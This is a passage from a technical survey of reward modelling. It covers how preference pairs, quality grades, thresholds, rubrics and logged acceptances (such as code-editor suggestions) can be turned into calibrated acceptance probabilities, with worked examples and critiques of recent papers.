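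Grades are also coarse. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness grade. Comparisons capture these finer distinctions but don't set a zero point. For example, NVIDIA's helpfulness model gave scores between about 0 and 4, but after preference training and extrapolation, the scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse one. Passing −15 through σ gives about three in ten million, which isn't the probability that the response is acceptable.

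Training on grades first and comparisons second improved the ranking but lost the scale. To keep the scale, a developer could continue training on the grades alongside the comparisons, much as Meta did with its labels for safe and unsafe responses. The two losses would need a conversion factor, because a difference of one grade need not correspond to log-odds of 1.

A predicted grade has to be converted into an acceptance probability. Wang and colleagues, who needed probabilities for a method of training policies, treated the predicted grade as the mean of a Beta distribution. They divided the grade by 4 to get a number p between 0 and 1 and used the parameters 24p and 24(1 − p), choosing the total of 24 to match the spread of the training data. The probability of each grade is the share of the distribution that falls in that grade's interval. If the boundary between grades 2 and 3 is 2.5,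 a predicted grade of 3 gives a 91% chance of a grade of 3 or higher, and a predicted grade of 2 gives an 11% chance.

The method assumes that the uncertainty around each prediction has a single peak. Suppose a factual answer deserves 4 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the two are equally likely. Regression predicts the average, 2. The Beta distribution then gives an 11% chance of a grade of 3 or higher, but the true chance is 50%. A loss on the average grade leads to the same prediction for an answer that everybody grades 2.

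### HelpSteer3 and the meaning of "much better"

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of compared pairs to 40,476, with responses from 17 language models. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions and included people with science degrees for the scientific questions, working programmers for the code, and fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English. The dataset uses the same seven options but has no grades. The researchers removed a pair if even one annotator judged neither response valid, so the data contain even less about unusable responses.

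They kept the scaled loss but stopped using RewardBench. The best models already exceeded 95% on it, and some of its items can be solved without judging quality. In its mathematics problems, for example, the preferred and rejected solutions present their final answers in different formats. On RM-Bench, which has fewer such cues, the model that had scored 94.1% on RewardBench scored 70.7%. On the hard items, where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted than the better one, it scored 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

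The results of training on the new pairs, compared with the same language model trained on the HelpSteer2 comparisons, were:

| Training pairs | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard items | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 comparisons | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, English only | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, other languages only | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, all | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

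On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the model trained on all the pairs did worse overall than either the model trained on English pairs or the one trained on pairs in other languages. The researchers connect this result with style, because the English model was affected much more by response length. It ranked a concise correct response above a concise incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but above a long incorrect one only 59.8%. For the model trained on other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

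The strength labels also differ between the parts. One company managed the annotators for English, and their preferences cluster around "better" on either side. A second company managed the annotators for other languages, and their preferences cluster around zero. The researchers suggest that the first company trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the prompts in other languages were easier, which would make the responses more alike. If the first explanation is right, the strength labels partly reflect how readily each group uses strong words. Comparing two responses cancels an annotator's general strictness but not this habit, so the scaled loss gives more weight to pairs from the firmer group even if their responses differ no more in quality.

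### Learning strength from rankings of preferences

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only the order of preference strengths within a group where they are comparable, such as one annotator's comparisons. Strength can be stated directly or inferred from the share of annotators who agree or the time someone took to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

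The method sorts a group's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and places an artificial item with the value 0 at the end. It then trains the score differences to reproduce this ranking. If d₁ is the score difference in the comparison with the strongest preference and d_k the one in the weakest, the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings, gives the ranking the probability

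P = ∏ e^(d_j) / (e^(d_j) + e^(d_(j+1)) + … + e^(d_k) + 1),

where the product runs over j from 1 to k. The loss is −log P. The 1 in the denominator comes from the artificial item, because e⁰ = 1. It keeps the differences positive, so that preferred responses score higher. With one comparison in the group, the formula becomes e^d/(e^d + 1) = σ(d), the plain Bradley–Terry model, so comparisons without any information about strength can still be part of the training data.

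Suppose an annotator makes two comparisons, one with a strong preference and one with a slight preference. If the score difference is 2 for the strong preference and 1 for the slight one, the ranking has a probability of 49%. If the differences are swapped, the probability falls to 22%. The plain Bradley–Terry model gives the two choices a joint probability of 64% in both cases, so it does not favour the first assignment.

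In simulations with known true scores and artificial response times, the method matched the accuracy of the plain loss with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and repeated each experiment with 30 random splits. Ranking pairs by how many of the four agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over the plain loss, and matched the plain loss's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using stated strength, which MultiPref records only as slight or clear, added 0.6 points, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response times did poorly, possibly because they included the time annotators spent writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

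HelpSteer2's strength labels partly measure agreement, the signal that worked best on MultiPref, because NVIDIA averaged the strengths given by three people, and an average is large only if they agree on the direction. This may explain why the scaled loss succeeded on HelpSteer2 despite the weak result for stated strength. It is less clear how much of the gain on MultiPref came from the ranking method, because the plain loss used as the baseline had no information about strength. A soft label set to the share of the four votes would have supplied the same information more simply.

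The trained differences are also no longer log-odds, since they have to fit the order of strengths as well as the choices. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring success by the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted score differences. Multiplying all predicted scores by ten doesn't change this correlation, so a model can have a perfect correlation and still be badly over-confident.

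The artificial item at zero also does not give a single score an absolute meaning. It marks a score difference of zero, where neither response is better, and this can be true of two excellent answers or two useless ones.

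## Three recent ways to tie scores to stated quality levels or criteria

NVIDIA's grades gave scores a reference point outside the pair, but most preference datasets have no grades. Three methods published in 2026 still learn from preference pairs but add a reference that is easier to obtain. One uses coarse quality levels, another uses thresholds on the quality of a single response, and the third uses written rules.

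### A distribution over quality levels

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues introduce the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which predicts how likely a response is to belong at each of nine quality levels. A language model reads the prompt, the response and some criteria. The researchers then rescale the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token so that they add up to one. When they need a single score, they use the average level, weighted by these probabilities.

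To get a preference probability, imagine drawing one level at random for each response. The model's probability that a person prefers A to B is the chance that A's level is higher:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ p_A(i) · P(B's level is below i),

where p_A(i) is the probability that A belongs at level i. Here is an example with three levels instead of nine:

| | Bad | Normal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 60% |
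| B | 30% | 50% | 20% |

A wins if it is normal and B is bad (9%), or if it is good and B is normal or bad (48%), for a total of 57%. B wins 13% of the time, and the remaining 30% are ties. If annotators preferred A, the loss is −log 0.57. Moving ten percentage points of A's probability from normal to good would raise its chance of winning to 62%.

The formula counts ties for neither response. If two responses both certainly belong at level 8, it gives each a zero chance of being preferred, so any label produces an infinite loss. If annotators split evenly on the pair, one of the best possible fits always puts the first response at 5 and puts the second at 1 or 9 with equal chance, although the votes give no evidence that the second response is erratic. A wide distribution can therefore arise because the loss penalises ties, as well as from real doubt about quality.

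Pairs alone also don't determine what the levels mean. A pair at levels 2 and 3 has the same loss as a pair at levels 8 and 9. Without further labels, the levels get their meaning from the criteria in the prompt and from what the language model already associates with high and low ratings.

To give the scores a fixed meaning, Chen and colleagues label responses as bad, normal or good, corresponding to levels 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. In the simplest version of their method, only combinations that match the labels count towards the probability. If A is labelled good and B normal in the example, the quantity to maximise is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Moving B from normal to bad could reduce the plain preference loss, but it would increase this one.

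The drawback of this version is that, when the two labels differ, training no longer favours moving a good response from 7 to 9. The researchers therefore enlarge the set of combinations that count, a method they call region flooding tuning, so that training again pushes the preferred response towards the top of its range and the other towards the bottom. The labels give meaning to the three ranges, but not to the difference between a 7 and a 9. Training can still use pairs without labels.

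The continuous version of the model gives each response a random score instead of a random level. It reduces to Bradley–Terry if the difference between the two scores follows a logistic distribution with mean r_A − r_B and scale 1. Independent scores with Gumbel noise of the same spread, as in the random-utility derivation, meet this condition. Nine levels can only approximate it, because a logistic difference has no upper or lower limit.

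In return, the nine levels can represent cyclic preferences, which no single score can. Suppose A is equally likely to be at level 2, 4 or 9, B at 1, 6 or 8, and C at 3, 5 or 7. A then beats B in 5 of 9 cases, B beats C in 5 of 9, and C beats A in 5 of 9. All three have an average level of 5, so using the average as the score removes the cycle.

The researchers trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 pairs, mostly from public datasets. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in their comparison. That gap combines the effects of the method, the data and the underlying language model. When the researchers changed only the loss, to Bradley–Terry, the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points lower on every benchmark.

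Adding level labels hardly changed the average. It fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points for the three smaller models and rose by 0.7 for the largest, though all four improved on a benchmark of verifiable answers. Chen and colleagues blame noise in the general data's labels, which an AI system assigned and people then corrected. Using a scale from 0 to 9 with uneven ranges changed the average by only 0.1 points. The ranking therefore barely depends on where the boundaries lie, so benchmark accuracy can't show which boundary is right.

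The labels had a clearer effect on single scores. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. Without level labels, the 32-billion-parameter model generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below. With labels, it scored the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. On RewardBench responses, the researchers also compared the model's confidence in its level with how often the level was right. The average gap was 10.6 percentage points without level labels and 5.2 with them. This gap measures calibration for single responses, but against labels checked by GPT-4o and people, not against users' decisions.

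A test on role-playing conversations comes closer to a practical decision. For 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each, the researchers checked the label of the highest-scoring response:

| Reward model | Top response is good | Top response is not bad |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.5% | 31.3% |
| Bradley–Terry | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| Bradley–Terry with margins based on the level labels | 53.4% | 55.7% |
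| OPRM without level labels | 54.1% | 56.1% |
| OPRM with level labels | 55.8% | 59.3% |

The Bradley–Terry model with margins had the same labels, so the last row's advantages of 2.4 and 3.6 points over it come from how OPRM uses them. Sampling error is about two points for each figure, but smaller when comparing models on the same questions. Even the best model ranked a bad response first for 41% of the questions. For some of these, every response may have been bad, and a developer would then need a score that shows they should all be rejected, rather than a better ranking.

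### Two thresholds for a mean and a variance

People can split evenly on a pair because they find the responses equally good or because they disagree strongly about at least one of them. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small score difference. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response a mean r and a standard deviation s instead. A person's impression of the response then comes from a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, and

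P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

Pairwise preferences can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation of each response's score. If two responses have means of 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the first is preferred with 92% probability. Adding 5 to both means doesn't change this probability, as is also true in the Bradley–Terry model. Tripling both means and both standard deviations doesn't change it either, because the factor cancels. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this second problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance. If responses are compared only within the same prompt, the shift and the factor can differ between prompts. A prompt with only two responses provides one probability from which to estimate two means and two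 standard deviations.

The remedy is to anchor the scores with a fixed threshold τ on the quality of a single response. The probability that an impression of the response exceeds τ is Φ((r − τ)/s). Such thresholds apply to one response at a time, so they can fix its level, whereas the thresholds of the ordered logit model divide the difference between two scores.

Suppose 84% of impressions of a response exceed a threshold of −1. Then (r + 1)/s = 1, which fits a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. A second threshold at 1 separates the two cases, because 16% of impressions exceed it in the first and 50% in the second. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ gives the two observed shares,

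s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

One anchor combined with preference pairs would still not fix the unit of the scores, because multiplying every standard deviation and every mean's distance from τ by the same factor changes neither the anchor probabilities nor the preference probabilities. The first anchor fixes the zero point, and the second fixes the unit. The paper's tables compare two anchors with none, so the argument against a single anchor is algebraic, not experimental.

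In simulations where the researchers knew the true means and standard deviations, the two-anchor model recovered both. Real preference datasets lack the labels the model needs, so the researchers made them by scoring every response with an existing model and placing the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the training-set scores. The scorer was either a small Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models that graded six qualities from 1 to 10. The training loss is the loss on the preference pairs plus 0.1 times the loss on these labels.

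These are the accuracies on RewardBench for reward models with 8 billion parameters:

| Training pairs | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

On MultiPref, the anchors clearly helped. They also lowered the average logistic-type loss on the benchmark from 0.52 to between 0.46 and 0.50, which means the predicted probabilities were better. On HelpSteer2, one set of anchors improved accuracy and loss, while the other two made both slightly worse.

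Part of the gain could come from the scorers' knowledge rather than from solving the mathematical problem. On their own, the Skywork model gets 93.1% on RewardBench and the DeepSeek models get 86.1% and 81.7%. Fang and colleagues did not include a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same extra labels, which would have separated the two explanations. However, the reward model trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors slightly outperformed that scorer, so the trained models don't merely reproduce their scorers' judgments.

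The labels in the experiments also differ from those in the theory. The proof assumes that the same impression decides both a vote and whether a response passes a threshold. In the experiments, people or reward models supply the votes, and a separate scorer gives each response one fixed label. The variance may then partly measure how hard the scorer is to predict, not how much people disagree.

In addition, a percentile is a weak absolute standard, because a quarter of the training responses would pass the upper threshold even if all of them were useless. The Skywork model's scores may also not be comparable across prompts, since it too learned from preference pairs.

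The model's form is nonetheless well suited to acceptance. If one of the thresholds, τ, were set from people's decisions to accept or reject responses, Φ((r − τ)/s) would be the probability that a response is accepted. With τ at 0, a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would have a 98% chance of acceptance, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 would have a 69% chance. A map from the mean alone would give both responses the same probability.

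### Written rules with learned weights

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, score images that a model has generated from a text prompt. For each of up to 20 written rules, they ask a vision-language model, which reads both text and images, whether the image satisfies the rule. The probability of "yes" is the rule's score s_j, between 0 and 1. The image's total score is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j s_j(x, y),

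where w_j is the weight of rule j.

The weights come from human preferences. If Δ_j is the preferred image's score on rule j minus the other image's score, the loss over all pairs is

L = −Σ log σ(Σ w_j Δ_j) + λ Σ |w_j|.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss for a linear score, with the rule scores in place of a hidden state. (The paper prints this term without its minus sign, which would reward wrong predictions.) The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute value of each weight instead of its square.

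An L1 penalty can set a weight to exactly zero because its slope doesn't weaken as the weight shrinks. Moving a weight away from zero always costs λ per unit. If the preference loss would fall by less than that, the best weight is zero. An L2 penalty of (λ/2)w² has a slope of λw, which vanishes at zero, so even a tiny benefit from a rule gives it some weight. Approximating the loss for one weight by a parabola with a curvature of 1 and setting λ to 0.5 gives these results:

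| Best weight without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |

The L1 and L2 penalties also treat duplicate rules differently. Splitting a weight of 2 equally between two identical rules leaves the L1 penalty unchanged but halves the L2 penalty. L2 therefore tends to keep both rules, while L1 can put all the weight on one if it is slightly more predictive.

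The L1 penalty in this experiment was mild. With 256 pairs and the researchers' setting, a rule tested alone gets a non-zero weight if its score differences sum to more than 2 or less than −2, a threshold of less than 0.01 per pair on average. If a useless rule's differences have mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, it has about a one-in-three chance of getting a positive weight. The limit of 20 rules and a check on separate validation pairs therefore have to remove some of the useless rules.

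Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, generates the rules from pairs with known preferences. It explains each choice and turns the explanation into general rules. After fitting the weights, the researchers keep the rules with the largest positive weights. They then give Gemini 16 of the pairs that the current rules get wrong and ask what is missing. The process runs for ten rounds.

Two other methods, OpenRubrics and CDRRM, generate rubrics from preference pairs for text. According to Kao and colleagues, OpenRubrics does this by contrasting preferred and rejected responses.

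The researchers tested the image rules on 1,000 expert-labelled pairs from MMRB2, a benchmark for models that judge images:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, scoring each image alone without rules | 26.5% |
| The same, with a tie counted as half right | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing the two images directly | 59.4% |
| HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the learned rules | 62.5% |

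Most of the jump from 26.5% to 62.5% comes from breaking ties, because the model without rules often gives both images the same score. The learned rules still beat direct comparison by a margin of 3 points, about twice the sampling error of a single result. HPSv3 reached 74.0% on the test set from its own training dataset, where the rules reached only 63.9%.

The L1 penalty accounts for little of the improvement in accuracy, and its main benefit is a short list of rules that people can read. An earlier method with equally weighted rules scored 59.1%, and adding the penalty alone raised accuracy to 59.2%. Keeping only positive weights raised it to 60.1%, and learning from mistakes over several rounds raised it to 61.3%. A more varied set of starting pairs accounted for the rest of the gain.

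Kao and colleagues emphasise that 256 pairs are enough, whereas conventional image reward models need tens or hundreds of thousands. However, they used an existing reward model to help pick those pairs from a larger dataset. Scoring an image also takes more computation, because the vision-language model has to run once for each of the 20 rules.

The total score runs from zero, if an image certainly fails every rule, to the sum of the weights, if it certainly satisfies them all. This scale is fixed, so no arbitrary constant is left for each prompt. But an image can have a high total and still be unusable, because the total is a sum over the rules. With 20 equally weighted rules, an image that lacks the requested object but satisfies the other 19 gets 95% of the maximum.

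Learning the weights from pairs also removes rules that both images usually satisfy. If almost no image in the data contains a watermark, a rule against watermarks has score differences near zero and gets no weight, even though people might reject every image with a watermark. A rubric learned from comparisons therefore describes what separates the available responses and can leave out basic requirements for acceptance.

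### Acceptance or agreement with the rubric's author

The three methods take their reference points from different places:

| Method | Reference point | Source of the reference in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| OPRM | Bad, normal and good levels | AI labels with human corrections for general data |
| Anchor guidance | Two percentiles of the training responses | An existing reward model or a language model |
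| AutoRubric-T2I | Satisfying each written rule | Rules from one AI model, judged by another and weighted by human preferences |

Only OPRM uses labels for a response's overall quality, and only its calibration test compares predicted levels with labelled ones. If OPRM passes that test, labellers would rate as good about 80% of the responses it gives an 80% chance of being good. None of the experiments described here tests whether the intended users would accept those responses.

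A developer could connect the two by asking users to accept or reject some responses at each level. Suppose they accept 90% of good responses, 30% of normal ones and no bad ones. Response A in the first example has probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for these levels, so its acceptance probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 63%. If stricter users accept 60% of good responses and 5% of normal ones, the figure falls to 38%, although the labellers' view of A hasn't changed.

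This calculation assumes that the level captures everything about a response that affects acceptance. If users reject long answers that the labellers call good, the 90% will be too high for long answers and too low for short ones. Predicting the labellers' levels more accurately would not correct this, because labellers and users apply different standards.

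## Learning what is acceptable from rejections and logged acceptances

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let annotators reject both responses in a pair, which distinguishes two useless responses from two excellent ones. Programmers make a similar decision many times a day when their editor suggests code and they either accept it or keep typing. Companies log these decisions in very large numbers. Both kinds of label tie a score directly to acceptance, without an intermediate scale of quality levels.

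### A score with rejection at zero

Economists call the choice to take none of the alternatives an outside option. Rho and Lee treat it as one more alternative with a score of its own. Every score carries Gumbel noise, as in the random-utility derivation of the Bradley–Terry model. With J responses on the screen, this leads to the multinomial logit model,

P(choose i) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_0) + e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_J)),

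where s_0 is the score of rejecting everything. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s_0) and writing r_i for s_i − s_0 gives

P(choose i) = e^(r_i) / (1 + e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_J)),

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_J)).

The outside option, rejecting every response, has a score of zero. Dividing the probability of choosing response i by the probability of rejecting every response therefore gives e^(r_i), so r_i is the log of these odds.

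Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0:

| Choice | Term in the formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | e^1 = 2.72 | 0.58 |
| B | e^0 = 1 | 0.21 |
| Reject both | 1 | 0.21 |

Among the annotators who choose a response, 73% choose A, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a score difference of 1. Adding 3 to both scores would leave this 73% unchanged but cut the share of rejections from 21% to 1%. The rejections therefore determine the level of the scores, which cannot be determined from preference pairs alone.

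If the annotator sees only one response, the formula reduces to σ(r), the acceptance probability, which is 73% for A and 50% for B. A's 58% in the table is lower because some annotators who would have accepted A prefer B. Rho and Lee call a response acceptable if its score is above zero, so people would accept it more than half the time. A developer who needs 90% acceptance would require a score of at least 2.2.

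The score s_0 can differ from prompt to prompt, since people may demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one. The model learns only how far each response lies above or below s_0, without estimating s_0 separately, so the arbitrary constant c(x) of ordinary reward models disappears.

The training loss is again the negative log of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, a rejection pushes A's score down by 0.58 and B's by 0.21. A choice of A pushes A's score up by 0.42 and B's down by 0.21. Unlike under the Bradley–Terry loss, the two pushes don't cancel, and the overall level of the scores settles where the model predicts as many rejections as annotators made.

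The model handles similar responses poorly. If annotators accept B half the time when they see it alone, the model predicts that they will reject both of two identical copies only a third of the time, because it assumes that each copy has independent noise. Real people would presumably still reject both copies half the time. Fitting that behaviour lowers B's score to −0.69, which implies an acceptance probability of 33% instead of the true 50%. Rho and Lee consider the independence assumption a tolerable approximation for their setting and say that closely related alternatives would need a richer noise model. But two responses that one language model writes to the same prompt are often closely related.

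### Why rebalancing biases the scores

When one label is much more common than the others, practitioners often resample the data to even out the shares. Rho and Lee warn against doing this with rejections, citing a 1977 result by the economists Charles Manski and Steven Lerman. If choice i has the share Q_i in the original data and H_i after resampling, the fitted score becomes

r_i + log(H_i / Q_i) − log(H_0 / Q_0).

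Suppose annotators compare two responses at a time and reject both in 80% of cases, choose the first in 10% and choose the second in 10%. Resampling the data so that each outcome makes up a third of it adds log 8, or 2.08, to every score. A response that people would accept 20% of the time then gets a predicted acceptance probability of 67%.

The shift is the same for every response in this example, so the ranking doesn't change, and a developer who recorded the original shares can subtract the shift. This correction doesn't work if the developer discards all the rejections, as NVIDIA did with the "neither response is valid" labels in HelpSteer2. With no rejections left, raising all the scores together always lowers the loss, so no finite level minimises it.

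The original share of rejections is also useful. If annotators reject most responses, Rho and Lee advise improving the policy that writes them. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough if annotators reject almost nothing.

### A test with simulated annotators

Rho and Lee tested the method on IMDB film reviews. They trained Gemma 3, a language model with 270 million parameters, to write positive reviews, then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it continue each one twice. They simulated the annotator's choices using an existing sentiment classifier, which scored each continuation from −1 (certainly negative) to 1 (certainly positive). The outside option always scored 0. They added Gumbel noise to the three scores and recorded the option with the highest total as the annotator's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

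These simulated annotators are very inconsistent because the noise is large compared with the scores. They accept a perfectly positive review, shown alone, only 73% of the time, and a perfectly negative one 27% of the time. They also follow the multinomial logit model exactly and apply the same standard to every prompt. The experiment therefore can't show whether people choose as the model assumes, or whether the model can learn standards that differ between prompts, which is the main reason for using it.

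Rho and Lee tested the reward model with best-of-n sampling on new prompts. They give the number of prompts as 1,000 in the text, but the counts in their detailed results add up to 2,000. They counted a false acceptance when the winning response scored above 0 on the reward model but below 0 on the classifier. False acceptances rose from 104 with n = 1 to 210 with n = 32, even though the winners' average classifier score also rose.

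Best-of-n selects the reward model's mistakes along with the good responses. Take a hard prompt, to which the policy never writes an acceptable response, and suppose the reward model wrongly scores 1% of the responses above zero. A single draw gives a false acceptance 1% of the time. With 32 draws, the chance that at least one response scores above zero is 1 − 0.99^32, or 28%, and best-of-32 then picks such a response. On easier prompts, more draws also produce more good responses, which counteracts this effect.

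### Raising the threshold with the number of draws

To counter this, the required score has to rise with n. Let F(t) be the share of responses to hard prompts that the reward model scores at or below t. The best of N independent responses scores at or below τ only if all of them do, which has the probability [F(τ)]^N. A single response stays at or below zero with probability F(0). Rho and Lee choose the threshold τ that makes the two equal:

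[F(τ)]^N = F(0), so F(τ) = F(0)^(1/N).

In the example, F(0) is 0.99. For N = 32, F(τ) must be 0.99^(1/32), or about 0.9997, so only about 3 in 10,000 responses to hard prompts may pass. The best of 32 then passes 1% of the time, as a single response does with a threshold of zero. In the experiment, the thresholds rose from 0.26 for 4 responses to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

The researchers combined the rule with a way of stopping early. The policy writes 16 responses, and the system returns the best one if it passes the threshold for 16. Otherwise the policy writes 16 more, and the best of all 32 has to pass the threshold for 32. They compared this with ordinary best-of-32 and a threshold of zero:

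| | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, passed | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, passed (false acceptances) | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable, failed | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, failed | 177 | 336 |

False acceptances fell by 70%, while the average classifier score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. A more serious drawback of the higher thresholds was that the system failed 884 of the 2,000 winners, 548 of which were acceptable. The average of 0.466 presumably includes the failed responses, because the average for passed responses alone should have risen. Any higher threshold would have reduced false acceptances, so the comparison doesn't show that this rule chooses a better threshold than simpler methods would. With a threshold of zero at both checks, stopping early saved 22% of the running time but gave 225 false acceptances.

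Checking twice also weakens the guarantee. In the example with F(0) = 0.99, it raises the chance that a hard prompt passes from 1% to 1.5%. With eight batches of four, the chance would be 2.7%.

Another problem is that the researchers used the reward model's own scores to identify hard prompts. They drew 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and kept the prompts where significantly fewer than 5% of responses scored above zero, which in practice means at most one response. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to many bad responses to a prompt, that prompt doesn't count as hard and so doesn't affect the thresholds.

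### Predicting which code suggestions programmers accept

When an editor shows a code suggestion, the user chooses between that one response and the outside option. The multinomial logit loss then reduces to the loss of an outcome reward model, with "accepted" in place of "correct". The problem of similar alternatives does not arise because the editor shows only one response.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of such logs from GitHub Copilot, which shows its suggestions as grey text after the cursor. Over two weeks, 535 Python programmers at Microsoft saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. The researchers trained a model based on decision trees to predict each decision from the code, the suggestion and the programmer's recent actions.

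For programmers who were not in the training data, the model predicted 81.1% of decisions correctly, while always predicting a rejection would be right about 78% of the time. Ranking is better measured by how often a randomly chosen accepted suggestion gets a higher predicted chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one. This happened 78% of the time, or 63% when the model had no information about the suggestion itself. Predicted and observed acceptance rates differed by 10 percentage points on average. That is a large error when the average acceptance rate is about 22%, although Mozannar and colleagues call the model well calibrated.

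Part of the difficulty is that acceptance depends on what the programmer is doing. In earlier work by the same researchers, 21 programmers rewatched their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each suggestion as one of twelve activities. For these 1,096 suggestions, knowing the activity raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%. A log doesn't record whether someone was reading the suggestion or thinking about something else.

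*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), which draws on large-scale industrial data, finds that personal coding habits and the particular project also help distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones, and proposes a personalised filter. An acceptance probability learned from logs therefore depends on who saw the suggestions and when, as well as on the suggestions themselves.

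### When a suggestion is worth showing

Mozannar and colleagues also worked out how likely acceptance has to be before showing a suggestion saves time. Let v be the time a programmer needs to check the suggestion, l the time spent waiting for it, w the time needed to write the code by hand, and e the time needed to edit the suggestion after accepting it. Every suggestion costs v + l. With probability p the programmer accepts it and saves w − e. If a rejection leaves the programmer with the same writing to do as before, showing the suggestion saves time on average when

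p > (v + l) / (w − e).

If checking takes 3 seconds, the suggestion appears at once, writing takes 20 seconds and editing takes 8, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. The threshold differs for every suggestion, and the researchers could not estimate it well. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they used fixed thresholds on the predicted acceptance probability.

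On past data, the researchers could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. Half of the hidden suggestions need not have been generated. With less caution, the researchers could have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. That would have removed a fifth of all accepted suggestions and raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 38%. (The paper gives 45.6%, because its formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6% of all suggestions.) These calculations assume that programmers would have behaved the same way with fewer suggestions.

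Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, builds the threshold into training instead. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with two colleagues, explains the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the acceptance probability is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

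0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so a policy that maximises its reward shows exactly those suggestions. In general, rewards of 1 − t and −t set the threshold at t. According to the post, an older version of Copilot used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%, though what the filter had learned to predict is unknown. If it predicted acceptance, rewards of 0.85 and −0.15 would set the same threshold.

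The reward depends on how the probability of acceptance compares with 25%, but training never requires the policy to output a probability. As Jain notes, the policy presumably forms some internal estimate of that probability, or at least of whether it exceeds 25%. A developer can't check such an estimate against observed frequencies, as Mozannar and colleagues did with their predictions.

Cursor updates the policy by making rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current policy, so Cursor releases a new version to its users and collects their decisions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If usage was similar for both models, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted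 ones. Cursor reported these figures itself, without error bars.

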